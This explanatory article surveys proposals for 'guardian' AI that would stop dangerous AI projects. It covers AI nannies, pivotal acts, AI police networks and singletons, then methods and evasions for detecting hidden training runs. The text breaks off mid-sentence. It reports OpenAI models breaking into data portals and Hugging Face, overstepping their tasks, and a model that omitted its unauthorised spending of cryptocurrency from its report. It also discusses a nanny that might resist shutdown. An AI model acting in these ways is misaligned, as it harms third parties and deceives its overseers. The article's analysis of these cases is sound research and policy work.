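# AI systems meant to stop others from building dangerous AI

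## Why one safe AI does not remove the danger from others

A guardian AI is an AI system that people use to keep others from building or using dangerous AI. It might search for hidden projects, shut them down, or help keep a hazardous ability from spreading. The idea responds to a gap in most work on AI safety. Even if one laboratory learns how to make its own model behave well, other laboratories, governments and anyone with enough hardware can still build a different one, and nothing obliges them to use the same methods.

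Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separate four dangers: an AI that escapes human control and disempowers humanity, people who use AI to cause mass harm (with biological weapons, for instance), an AI-related war between great powers, and a lasting lock-in of harmful conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. They think the default path probably ends in catastrophe. That is a strong view, and the case for worrying about other people's AI requires only that some systems will have dangerous capabilities (abilities that could cause mass harm, such as designing weapons, attacking computer networks at scale or escaping human control) and that not everyone who builds or obtains such a system will be careful with it.

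### Local and global solutions

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) distinguishes local solutions, which affect one AI system, from global solutions, which affect every AI that anyone might build. Examples of local solutions include training an AI to pursue human goals and "boxing" it by cutting off its access to the outside world. The paper criticizes the literature for proposing many local solutions and few global ones, even though a local solution that nobody can apply everywhere "cannot in itself determine the course of human history".

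They sort the global solutions by one variable, the number of advanced AI systems that end up existing:

- No AI. Governments ban the technology, or restrict some ingredient that it cannot do without, such as chip factories, of which the world had about 200 in 2019.
- One AI. The first superintelligent system prevents anyone from creating another.
- Many AIs. A net of systems acts as a police force, and its members together outmatch any single rogue.
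- Humans inside AI. People become part of the advanced systems, through brain implants or computer emulations of human minds.

The groups overlap because some kind of guardian AI can be part of each one. A ban needs enforcement, and the simplest preventive system that Turchin and colleagues consider is a surveillance network that enforces a ban without much intelligence of its own. Even the merger of humans with AI needs policing, because a more powerful AI that does not need humans could arise inside the merged system.

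A local solution can become global if states agree to impose it, or if the first AI built on it becomes a singleton, a single power at the top of the world order that can prevent challenges to itself. Turchin and colleagues also discuss giving or selling a good safety method to every developer. That would help with accidents but not with malice, since a developer who can reliably choose an AI's goals can choose bad ones.

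### The second system problem

In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight illustrates the difficulty with a very short story, which assumes that AI is dangerous by default and that safe AI is possible. A smart and careful person solves the extremely hard problem of making an AI that would never hurt anyone or build another AI that could. Somebody else sees how well it works and decides to make one too, but is sloppy and gets the safety part wrong, and everyone dies.

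Nothing in the story depends on a flaw in the careful person's system, and this is what makes it awkward for the view that technical safety research is the whole job. Somebody also has to make sure that no one builds an unsafe AI, anywhere, ever. The obvious tools for that are regulation, secrecy about research, restricted access to hardware and mass surveillance. As dynomight points out, they have little to do with the technical problem of making an AI safe, and they may be harder. (A safe AI that itself protects everyone from the unsafe ones would be an exception, though dynomight has doubts about it.)

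The obvious objection is to the claim that "everyone dies". If a careless person's AI could do only limited damage, the world could survive the occasional accident. To test this, dynomight borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. People in that world could give up their cities and spread out. At the average population density of the continental United States, about 1,200 people would live within the heavy-damage radius of the most powerful American warhead, which is about 3 km. Each explosion would be horrible, but civilisation would survive. This reasoning does not carry over easily to AI, which, unlike a bomb, can look for ways round a precaution. If humanity split into isolated groups to stop an engineered plague, a cleverer adversary could make one that birds carry.

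A more hopeful view is that the rogue system would face many other AIs whose combined intelligence exceeds its own. Turchin and colleagues take this seriously, but they note that a dangerous AI could do something local and fast, such as building a very large cobalt bomb or releasing a virus. The danger therefore depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, which is how many resources a successful attack takes compared with defending against it. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about this balance because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

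### The arithmetic of repeated risk

Even if each AI project is fairly safe, the total risk grows with the number of projects. Suppose that 20 independent projects each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The probability that all 20 get through a year safely is $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82, which leaves a yearly risk of about 18%. Over five years, or 100 project-years, the risk is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

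These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the 1%. The 20 is also a guess, but it is roughly consistent with an estimate by Turchin and colleagues, who put the number of AI teams in 2019 within an order of magnitude of 100, with around ten large companies doing most of the research. The exercise is useful for seeing which changes affect the total.

| Twenty independent projects | Risk in one year | Risk over five years |
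|---|---|---|
| All at 1% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| One perfectly safe, nineteen at 1% | 17.4% | 61.5% |
| Nineteen at 0.1%, one at 10% | 11.7% | 46.3% |
| All at 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

Making one laboratory perfectly safe lowers the five-year risk by about two percentage points. If nineteen laboratories become ten times safer while the last becomes ten times less safe, that last one accounts for most of the remaining danger. Even a small constant risk accumulates over time. If all twenty laboratories each had a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance of a catastrophe would reach one half after about 35 years, so the yearly risk has to keep falling if the total is to stay low.

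Real projects are not independent, because they use similar methods and may share the same flaw. The yearly risk of at least one failure ranges from 1%, if all 20 projects would fail together or not at all, to 20%, if no two could fail in the same year. Assuming independence gives a figure near the top of that range, so accounting for shared causes mostly lowers the estimate. For example, suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be easy to control (no risk) or hard to control (2% risk per project per year). Each project still looks like a 1% risk to an observer who cannot tell which is true, but the five-year risk drops from 63% to about 43%. The lower figure offers limited comfort because, if control is hard, every project has the problem at once, including any that might have helped the others.

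Rivalry can raise the risk from each project, because a team that fears losing has a reason to skimp on safety. Turchin and colleagues cite work by Bostrom and others on competing teams, which found that fewer teams meant less overall risk, and that teams did better when they did not know one another's capabilities or their own. If the presence of nineteen rivals raised each project's yearly risk from 1% to 2%, the combined yearly risk across all twenty would be about 33%, again assuming independence.

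### How a capability spreads

A dangerous capability can spread to more actors even if nobody founds a new laboratory. This spread, called proliferation, can happen in several ways, which call for different countermeasures.

Other developers can reach the same capabilities independently. Inventors often reach the same result at nearly the same time; as Turchin and colleagues recall, the first two patent applications for the telephone arrived within three hours of each other in 1876. AI developers read much of the same research and buy similar chips, so near-ties should be common. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* (Henrys) quotes Matt Suiche, an engineer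 at the security firm Tolmo, who said that his company's agents already got similar results without the latest models. Tolmo works on AI agents for cybersecurity, which is a reason for some caution about his claim. If he is right, several groups already had this ability when the public first heard of it.

Stealing a model is quicker than training one. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. A thief who copies them avoids the entire cost of training and can then retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Barnett and Scher list strong security for weights among their open research questions, along with security for "algorithmic secrets", the know-how behind the training, which a departing employee can take without copying any files.

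Distillation lets a developer copy some of a stronger model's abilities without breaking into anyone's systems. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to its model Claude without permission. By Anthropic's count, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and generated over 16 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

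In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) went further. It names six firms and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, significantly shortening timelines and lowering costs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract its models' "protected reasoning", the internal record of how a model works through a task. The operators got at the reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the models, without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

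China rejects the distillation claims and has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. The accusing companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, and outsiders can't easily judge how much of the Chinese firms' progress comes from distillation. But the technique clearly works, since American laboratories use it on their own models. Anthropic adds that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible because the copier chooses which answers to train on and has little reason to include the refusals.

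Dangerous capabilities can also spread through open release. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so nobody has to steal them. Barnett and Scher expect the default path to include the open release of highly capable models, which they think would drastically increase the risk from malicious actors. Many of the flagship Chinese models are open-weight, as Martindale notes, and a laboratory that distils a closed model and openly releases the result passes the ability on to everyone with the hardware to run it. Open models trail the best closed ones, which allows some time to respond, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

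The last route is falling cost. The field is still small because of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Barnett and Scher note that training at the frontier takes many thousands of advanced chips, and warn that this could change. Suppose the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability halved every year (another invented number). A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in ten years, which a mid-sized company could afford.

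A careful developer can reduce part of this danger by guarding its weights, banning suspicious accounts and declining to publish. It cannot control whether a stranger reaches the same result independently, or the price of compute.

### Capability and alignment

To stop others from building dangerous AI, a guardian AI would have to act on projects that its owners do not control. Whether anyone should want such a system depends on its capability and its alignment, which are easy to confuse. Capability is what a system can accomplish when it tries. Alignment is the degree to which it pursues what its designers or legitimate controllers intend and stays within what they authorise.

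An AI system can be very capable and, on a given occasion, very poorly aligned. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes skilled work by OpenAI models that went well outside their tasks. Models assigned to look up public data instead broke into the live systems, forged tokens and took records that were not public. Another model, left without funds for a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and omitted this from its report.

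A simple program that sorts incoming mail is an example of the reverse. It puts messages into the folders its owner chose and touches nothing else. It is about as well aligned as its owner could want, but it would be useless against a hidden data centre or the models that Kovacs describes.

The skill a model needs to get into a data portal is close to the skill a guardian AI would need to shut down a secret training run. If a guardian AI exceeded its instructions as those models did, it would itself be a dangerous AI, and one authorized to break into other people's systems. What abilities and character would an AI need to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading?

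## Proposed designs for an AI that stops others

Published designs range from surveillance software that is useless outside its task to a superintelligence that runs the world. Nobody has built any of them, and some are described in only a few pages. They differ most in who decides what to stop. In some, the AI follows orders from a government or a project, while in others it makes the decisions itself.

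### A nanny built from narrow AI

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Ben Goertzel proposed an AI Nanny, a global monitoring system that would hold back more dangerous technology. It would be considerably smarter than people but would not rapidly improve itself. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin objects that a superintelligent nanny brings back the control problem it was supposed to postpone, and looks for the simplest system that could do the job.

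Turchin argues that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can handle about any problem a person can), is both too dangerous to build and necessary. It is too dangerous because nobody can prove it safe or test it in small steps. It is necessary because, without powerful AI, nobody can watch every laboratory on Earth or reliably stop other global disasters, such as an engineered pandemic. One could try to resolve this by making AI an extension of a human brain, or by running a copy of a human mind on a computer. Turchin instead gives up generality. His AI nanny would get its power from large amounts of data and a state's resources, and would need little intelligence of its own.

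Turchin's proposed components are mostly extensions of technology that existed when he wrote. They include software like Palantir's, which searches large databases for hidden connections between people, along with face recognition, code-breaking programs, simulations that predict how people will behave, and game-playing systems adapted to military strategy. People would combine these into one working system, probably inside the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower. Turchin names the American National Security Agency and the Chinese government as the most likely builders. A secret agency can read everything civilian researchers publish without sharing its own work, so it should always be somewhat ahead of public knowledge.

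The plan has four steps:

1. A state gains a decisive advantage over all others, and knows that it has one.
2. It uses the advantage to take over the world.
3. It sets up a global surveillance system, the "AI Police", to control every source of global risk, including biological and nuclear weapons as well as unauthorized AI research.
4. It bans advanced AI research, or lets it advance slowly along some safe path.

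Knowing that one has the advantage is hard. The United States had nuclear superiority in the 1940s, but in 1947 the Soviet Union created doubt about its own progress by vaguely claiming that the nuclear secret was no longer a secret. Turchin proposes getting ahead in spying first. In his example, the builders of the British machines that broke the German Enigma cipher could infer that Germany had nothing similar, because a country with such machines would have switched to harder codes. Any lead might last no more than a year, so its owner would have to decide quickly whether to use it.

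The AI Police would identify people and companies doing forbidden research, and would place monitoring instruments inside every research centre capable of it. It would also try to predict offences by searching for early signs of dangerous AI work. Turchin imagines this working much as it did in New Orleans, where police used Palantir's software to pick out potential criminals from their social network activity and then watched them more closely. An advantage in gathering intelligence converts easily into policing, but a program that can win a nuclear war is no help in finding a hidden laboratory.

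Turchin does not recommend any of this. He presents it as the logical course for a hypothetical rational agent, and writes that "there is nothing good about such a plan". A state that overestimated its lead could start a world war. If it won, it might become a corrupt, totalitarian world government, and its opponents might turn to catastrophic terrorism. The surveillance system could have a blind spot at its own centre, as overcentralized systems often do. Without more advanced AI, the new government might not see the next danger coming, but building that AI would bring back the control problem. He much prefers a United Nations committee for preventing global risks, although he thinks even this would need AI Police to monitor research.

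The proposal also relied on narrow AI advancing while general AI lagged behind. That assumption now looks wrong, since the models that broke into data portals and into Hugging Face were general-purpose. A government that wanted a narrow AI nanny now would have to leave more capable general models unused and trust its rivals to do the same.

### A nanny smarter than people

Goertzel wanted more time before the Singularity, the hypothetical point when AI starts changing the world faster than people can follow. He argues that nobody can halt technology, that small groups can do more and more damage with less money and skill, and that human institutions are losing the ability to keep watch. He also claims that a nanny is much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that stays benevolent as it rewrites itself. He thinks the arrangement should be temporary because a permanent ban on new technology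 would be undesirable. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

Goertzel's list of required properties begins with the machine itself, which would have:

- general intelligence above the human level, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes
- connections to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, both online and physical
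- control of a huge number of robots, and links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of buildings
- an architecture with explicit goals, which chooses whatever actions it calculates will best achieve them.

The goals that its builders would program into it include:

- a strong inhibition against changing those goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence
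- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose, if they knew in advance
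- a mandate to listen to intelligent, thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.

Goertzel describes this as a sketch of a general class of systems, and some of the items are in tension. He calls the nanny's intelligence "somewhat above the human level", but the gap between apes and people was large enough to leave the fate of apes in human hands. Turchin and colleagues accordingly class this nanny as a form of superintelligence. The handover also requires an exception to the nanny's main work of holding back dangerous AI, because somebody has to develop its more intelligent successor in the meantime.

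Goertzel rejects the worry that the nanny would become a tyrant. He argues that greed and corruption are facts about human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no reason to replace them with selfish ones. He may be right about greed, but a nanny could hold on to power without being greedy, because it is instructed to prevent whatever threatens its work, and a device for switching it off would be such a threat. The inhibition against opposing a strong majority might restrain it, if it judged correctly what the majority would think.

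Goertzel sees two possible ways to install the system. One party could impose it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they do today. He thinks such cooperation would become easier as leaders came to see the danger.

He acknowledges several weaknesses. Nobody can specify the goals precisely, and telling the nanny to be open-minded is only a partial remedy because it could misinterpret that instruction too. The builders might also secretly include an override that made it obey them alone. An open, international and democratic project would reduce this risk, and he adds that builders suspected of hiding an override could expect others to capture and torture them for the password. He answers only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody notices a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it is too late to undo the mistake.

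In the essay, the protection lasts up to 200 years, a number Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. If the hard problems were still unsolved by then, people could launch the nanny again. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny designed to prevent the Singularity permanently.

Turchin and colleagues suggest some designs that fall between this machine and a surveillance network. A large international project, comparable to the CERN physics laboratory, could build an AI that relied on an enormous store of recorded solutions and data about the world. They suggest building it from many opaque neural networks, so that it could not easily improve itself, and making it too large to leak onto the internet. Opaque parts would also make it harder for its owners to check. A more controversial option is an "AI king", a copy of a human mind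 running on fast hardware, whose main mission would be to prevent other AIs. They hope for a system that is strong enough to control research but that people can still control.

### An AI that acts once

Both nannies would have to watch the world for years. A limited AI might instead perform one large action that permanently changed the situation, after which its operators would need nothing more from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularized the term "pivotal act" for such an action. He described the idea in 2015 on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects.

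Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Originally, "pivotal" also covered disasters, such as an AI destroying humanity. Researchers lacked a word for only the good events, and by late 2021 they were using "pivotal" for good events that settle the outcome or drastically improve the odds.

Yudkowsky chose the extremely long timescale because he expected people to stretch the term to cover whatever they were already working on. He called it a "guarded" term and deliberately defined it narrowly. In his example, an AI so tightly restricted that it can only show whether certain preselected theorems are provable fails the test. It could help mathematics, which is useful for AI safety, but every other AI project would continue as before. An AI that copied fifty researchers into computers and ran them at 10,000 times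 normal speed would pass, because they would no longer be racing against everyone else. Each day would give each researcher about 27 years to work on alignment, though they could still fail.

Arbital also uses the analogy of a deck of cards in which the red aces are good superintelligences and the black aces are bad ones. Someone keeps dealing until an ace turns up. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. Raising it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, because the game would be much the same afterwards.

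People who discuss stopping others generally mean a single action, usually carried out with a powerful AI, that ends the danger from other AI projects for a long time. Arbital's examples include a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, preferably only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. It lists a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case. Both AI nannies come close to that description.

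The term spread slowly. The blog post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* dates its use in discussion, from memory, to 2020, and its much wider use to after the institute published a series of conversations in 2021. Most people seem to have picked it up from context without reading the definition, and the post criticizes them for applying it to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One reader replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a plan for using the time. If humanity only has to survive six years for some other project to solve the problem for good, then six years of protection is enough. This seems the sensible way to judge any temporary guardian, including a nanny with a 200-year term.

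The designer's task is to find a pivotal act so limited that an AI able to do little else would be much safer to build. According to Arbital, this is difficult because most of the interesting acts seem to need general intelligence, and doing them safely can require a very detailed grasp of what people value. An AI can also be so limited that it is safe but useless for this purpose. Yudkowsky has also argued that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act.

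His best-known example is to melt all the GPUs, the chips on which developers train most advanced AI. A wiki entry also called *Pivotal act* gives the wording as "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs" and traces it to a discussion between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky offers this as a measure of how powerful an AI would have to be, and does not propose that anyone do it. It works as a measure because an AI that could do it could probably also stop rival projects in some gentler way. As a plan it would be needlessly hard. The machines would have to find every GPU on Earth, including those in homes and hospitals, and most of the safety problem is making sure they damage nothing else. They would also have to stop chip factories from making more GPUs.

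Some people think the search for one decisive act is a mistake. In the comments on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a reader compares the problem to nuclear power plant safety. Commandos could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but most of a plant's safety comes from many layers of ordinary precautions. Another reader answers that this is only a rule of thumb, and people who rely on it will not notice when they are in the exceptional case. Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity needs a large change of course, but objects to getting all of it from a single person, institution or AI system.

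### AIs that police one another

In an AI police network, many systems share the work and watch each other as well as outsiders. If a single AI did the work alone and had a hidden fault, nothing would correct it. Turchin and colleagues compare the network to the immune system, which stops a single cancerous cell from growing without limit.

In a group of AIs, protection is meant to come from the variety of the members' goals as well as from their combined intelligence. If the designers of one AI made a mistake about what it should value, the group would still include others with different values. For this to work, the members would have to find cooperation worthwhile, settle their conflicts peacefully and let each other see what they were doing. They would also have to be truly different, because a thousand copies of one model would share its faults and have difficulty catching them.

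Such a network could grow out of an agreement between today's developers to share their ideas, data and results. No member could then get far ahead of the rest, and outsiders would miss some of the benefits. The members could also buy up the spare computing hardware that a rogue AI would need to grow. Secrecy would become a warning sign. In 1939, for example, German scientists stopped publishing articles about uranium, which suggested that they were working on a bomb.

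An outsider could exploit this openness by taking whatever the members published, contributing nothing, and starting to improve an AI of its own. Turchin and colleagues also leave open whether the network would be stable, since it could end in a war between AIs or a dictatorship by one of them. Relations between the AIs would depend largely on how many there were. Two would resemble the Cold War, and a few dozen would be more like today's nation states. With thousands or billions, each no more than slightly smarter than a person, relations might be similar to those in human society. The slower AI progress is, the more systems are likely to reach the top level together.

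Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services" is a proposal for a large collection of superhuman tools, each with a narrow job and none with goals of its own. Turchin and colleagues think these tools could supply the necessary surveillance, so policing AI development need not require independent agents. They consider this approach among the safest to extend to the whole world. However, a tool usually becomes more efficient when someone turns it into an agent, so the services could gradually become the kind of AI they were meant to prevent.

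### A project with a decisive lead, or an AI that rules

The designs so far begin with a machine. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, begins with the end of the danger and works back to what could bring it about. A fast takeoff is a rapid rise from modest AI to AI far beyond human ability. Dewey assumes that many projects will be unable or unwilling to invest enough in controlling such a system. He finds four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the danger:

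- International coordination, in which governments act together to prevent dangerous projects.
- A sovereign AI, which is a superintelligence that acts independently on a global scale.
- An AI-empowered project, in which a group of people uses AI to gain the power to stop a takeoff elsewhere.
- Some other decisive technological advantage, which gives somebody the same power without AI.

Only the sovereign AI and the AI-empowered project are fully guardian AIs, although governments could use AI to enforce an agreement. These two designs differ in who is in charge. The people running an AI-empowered project choose its targets and can change their minds, so the world depends on their judgement and restraint. A sovereign AI takes no further orders, so the outcome depends on the goals its makers gave it. The narrow AI Nanny is close to an AI-empowered project run by a government. Goertzel's nanny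 is closer to a sovereign AI, but it would hold power for a limited time and have to listen to people.

Turchin and colleagues also report Dewey's distinction between proactive and reactive protection. A proactive AI prevents other advanced AIs from being created, if necessary by attacking them first. A reactive AI lets other projects continue and steps in to limit a takeoff or make it safe. This leaves people much freer, but the AI has to notice the takeoff and respond before the new AI becomes too strong, and a fast takeoff could leave it little time. Proactive protection avoids that deadline but may require attacking projects that have not yet harmed anyone, which could be an act of war if they are in another country.

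Dewey thinks an AI that does not improve itself could be enough for either approach. Such an AI might gain a decisive advantage by being very good at designing weapons or planning strategy, as the researcher Kaj Sotala has argued. If so, an AI-empowered project could stop others from building a superintelligence without first building one itself.

### One power at the top

Several of these designs would end in a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent challenges to itself and effectively control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code, if everybody adopted it and reliably enforced it on each other.

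A singleton could limit itself to enforcing a few background conditions, such as basic security. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence so limited that people hardly notice it. A guardian AI that only stopped dangerous AI projects could be a singleton of this sort. The members of an AI police network might form one together if they could reliably agree to act together. An AI that performed one pivotal act and then shut down would not by itself create a singleton, since nobody would be left with the power to stop the next challenger.

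Bostrom is attracted to the idea because a singleton can solve global coordination problems, including arms races that nobody wants but no country can safely leave. The danger is that a bad singleton ruins a whole civilization. When a country is badly run today, its people can emigrate, its competitors can overtake it or intervene, and people can see from better-run countries that something else is possible. None of this would help under a bad singleton, although a good one might keep a variety of societies to reduce the risk.

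Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection would make a singleton easier to create, while widespread cryptography could make some kinds harder to create. It might last forever if its security technology could prevent every internal challenge. Goertzel included a date for giving up control in his AI nanny's goals, but the definition of a singleton doesn't require one.

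| Design | Autonomy | Breadth of ability | Who gives orders | How long the protection lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI Nanny | Low | Many separate narrow skills | The state that owns it | While that state stays dominant |
| Superhuman AI Nanny | High, within fixed goals | General, above human level | Nobody from day to day; its builders set the goals | Up to 200 years, renewable; one version is permanent |
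| AI for one pivotal act | Limited to one task | As narrow as the act allows, which may still be general | Its operators | Ideally until a lasting solution is ready |
| AI police network | High, with mutual checks | Superhuman in combination | The members, by negotiation | While the members cooperate |
| AI-empowered project | Low to moderate | Enough for a decisive lead | The people who run the project | While the lead lasts |
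| Sovereign AI | Complete | Superintelligent | Nobody | No built-in end |
| Singleton | Depends on its form | Depends on its form | The agency at the top, which may be elected | Possibly for ever |

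## Finding and stopping a dangerous AI project

Any guardian AI would have to detect a dangerous project, judge how dangerous it is, stop it, and keep it from starting again. People already do parts of this work with sales records, satellites, inspectors and courts, so the case for using AI depends on what it would add.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists about 35 technical measures that could help, from counting chips to tracking researchers, and grades how ready the technology is for each. A measure gets "high" if no technological hurdle remains and "low" if nobody has even a working prototype. Many of the measures graded "high" are old-fashioned, such as following shipments, inspecting data centres, spying and protecting whistleblowers. "Automated auditors", AI systems that watch AI development for forbidden activity,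 are graded "low". Because the grades cover only the technology, tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for also gets "high", though many people would object to it.

### Detecting a project

A large AI project needs thousands of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, and that governments could stop production wherever tracking failed.

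The chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research organization, counted 20.2 million AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Much of the rest probably has ordinary owners too, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips could be unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the chips to particular buildings, although it looked only for large buildings.

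People can find big data centres by the electricity they use and the heat they give off. A site with 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip used as a yardstick, draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier that recognizes data centres. In its test, it found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

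Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to check. But a site with 100 H100s uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses.

These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. But the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. A hidden project also has to buy equipment, hire specialists and keep them quiet. A whistleblower can reveal a site that satellites would miss, but a small project has fewer people who might talk.

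An AI could search all these traces together. An unusual electricity contract, an order for chillers from an unknown company and a few engineers who have stopped publishing may each look innocent, and human analysts don't have time to compare every such record with every other. Turchin wanted Palantir-style software to do this for his narrow AI nanny. Such a search could plausibly find some medium-sized projects that people would miss, but neither Koopmanschap and Barten nor Barnett and colleagues report a test of it. It also can't identify a project whose only outward sign is something as ordinary as an air conditioner.

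Combining records in this way would also expose legitimate secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, an article on the lessons of arms control, warns that power use, satellite images, hiring and supply shipments could together reveal a country's schedule for developing models, or how quickly it could mobilize its computers in a crisis. A government that expects this may refuse to share the records.

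### Telling training from other work

To judge whether a building full of chips is a danger, inspectors have to know what the chips are doing. In many proposals, the first step is to determine whether they are training a model or only running a finished one, which engineers call inference. The two are physically different. For each piece of text, a training run has to run the model and work out how the weights should change, which together take about three times as much energy as running the model alone. It then has to update the weights.

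Several kinds of sensor can detect this difference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia GPUs, such as temperature and power use. Their detector recognized training with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one GPU and distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

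It may be possible to recognize training from a meter on the whole building's power supply. GPUs that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the power use of the whole site pulses. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations. Because the method detects the pulse, any other work with a similar rhythm can also set it off.

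A developer can disguise a training run, but this usually makes training less efficient. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. The best one updated only a small add-on set of weights and mixed these updates with ordinary inference. Without earlier examples of that disguise, their detector caught it only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in power during each update raised the rate to at least 98%. The best disguise against the building's meter was to vary the amount of work in each pulse. It hid 73% of five-minute observations, but in a small real training run it nearly doubled the compute needed for the same result. In simulation, monitoring for a full day still caught 87% of such runs.

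Rahman and Tajdari alternated between improving the disguises and the detector for five rounds. In the last round, the evader had a copy of the previous detector and trained only while the copy showed a low probability of training. Tricks of this kind got past the old detector up to 94% of the time. After learning from some of these tricks, the detector caught 43% to 87% of cases that used a trick it had not seen. Runs spread over several GPUs were much harder to hide, and the detector caught at least 99.6% of them. This is encouraging because a dangerous project will probably need many GPUs.

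An inspector must also be able to trust the measurements. The readings from Rahman and Tajdari's counters pass through software that the GPU operator controls, so the operator could falsify them. Their method therefore needs tamper-resistant readings, which current GPUs don't provide. An outside probe avoids this problem but can have others. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that compares a GPU's electric current with recordings of permitted work and flags anything that looks different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically after three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

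However, the inspector has to make the reference recordings on the operator's own hardware, and the operator could secretly train a model while this happens. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training altogether. The monitor gave no warning of the fault, and a test with undisguised training would not have exposed it.

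None of these methods has yet been shown to work in a real data centre with thousands of chips. The probes monitored a single GPU, Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight, and the building-level detection results come from simulated power data. Distinguishing training from inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the two may come to look more alike, and that developers can increasingly make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer. A detector that looks only for training would miss these gains in capability.

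### False alarms

An accurate detector can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm, if what it looks for is rare enough. Suppose that data centres run 100,000 jobs, of which 5 are dangerous. A detector flags 99% of the dangerous jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It should catch about 4.95 of the dangerous jobs, on average, and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The share of its alarms that are real is

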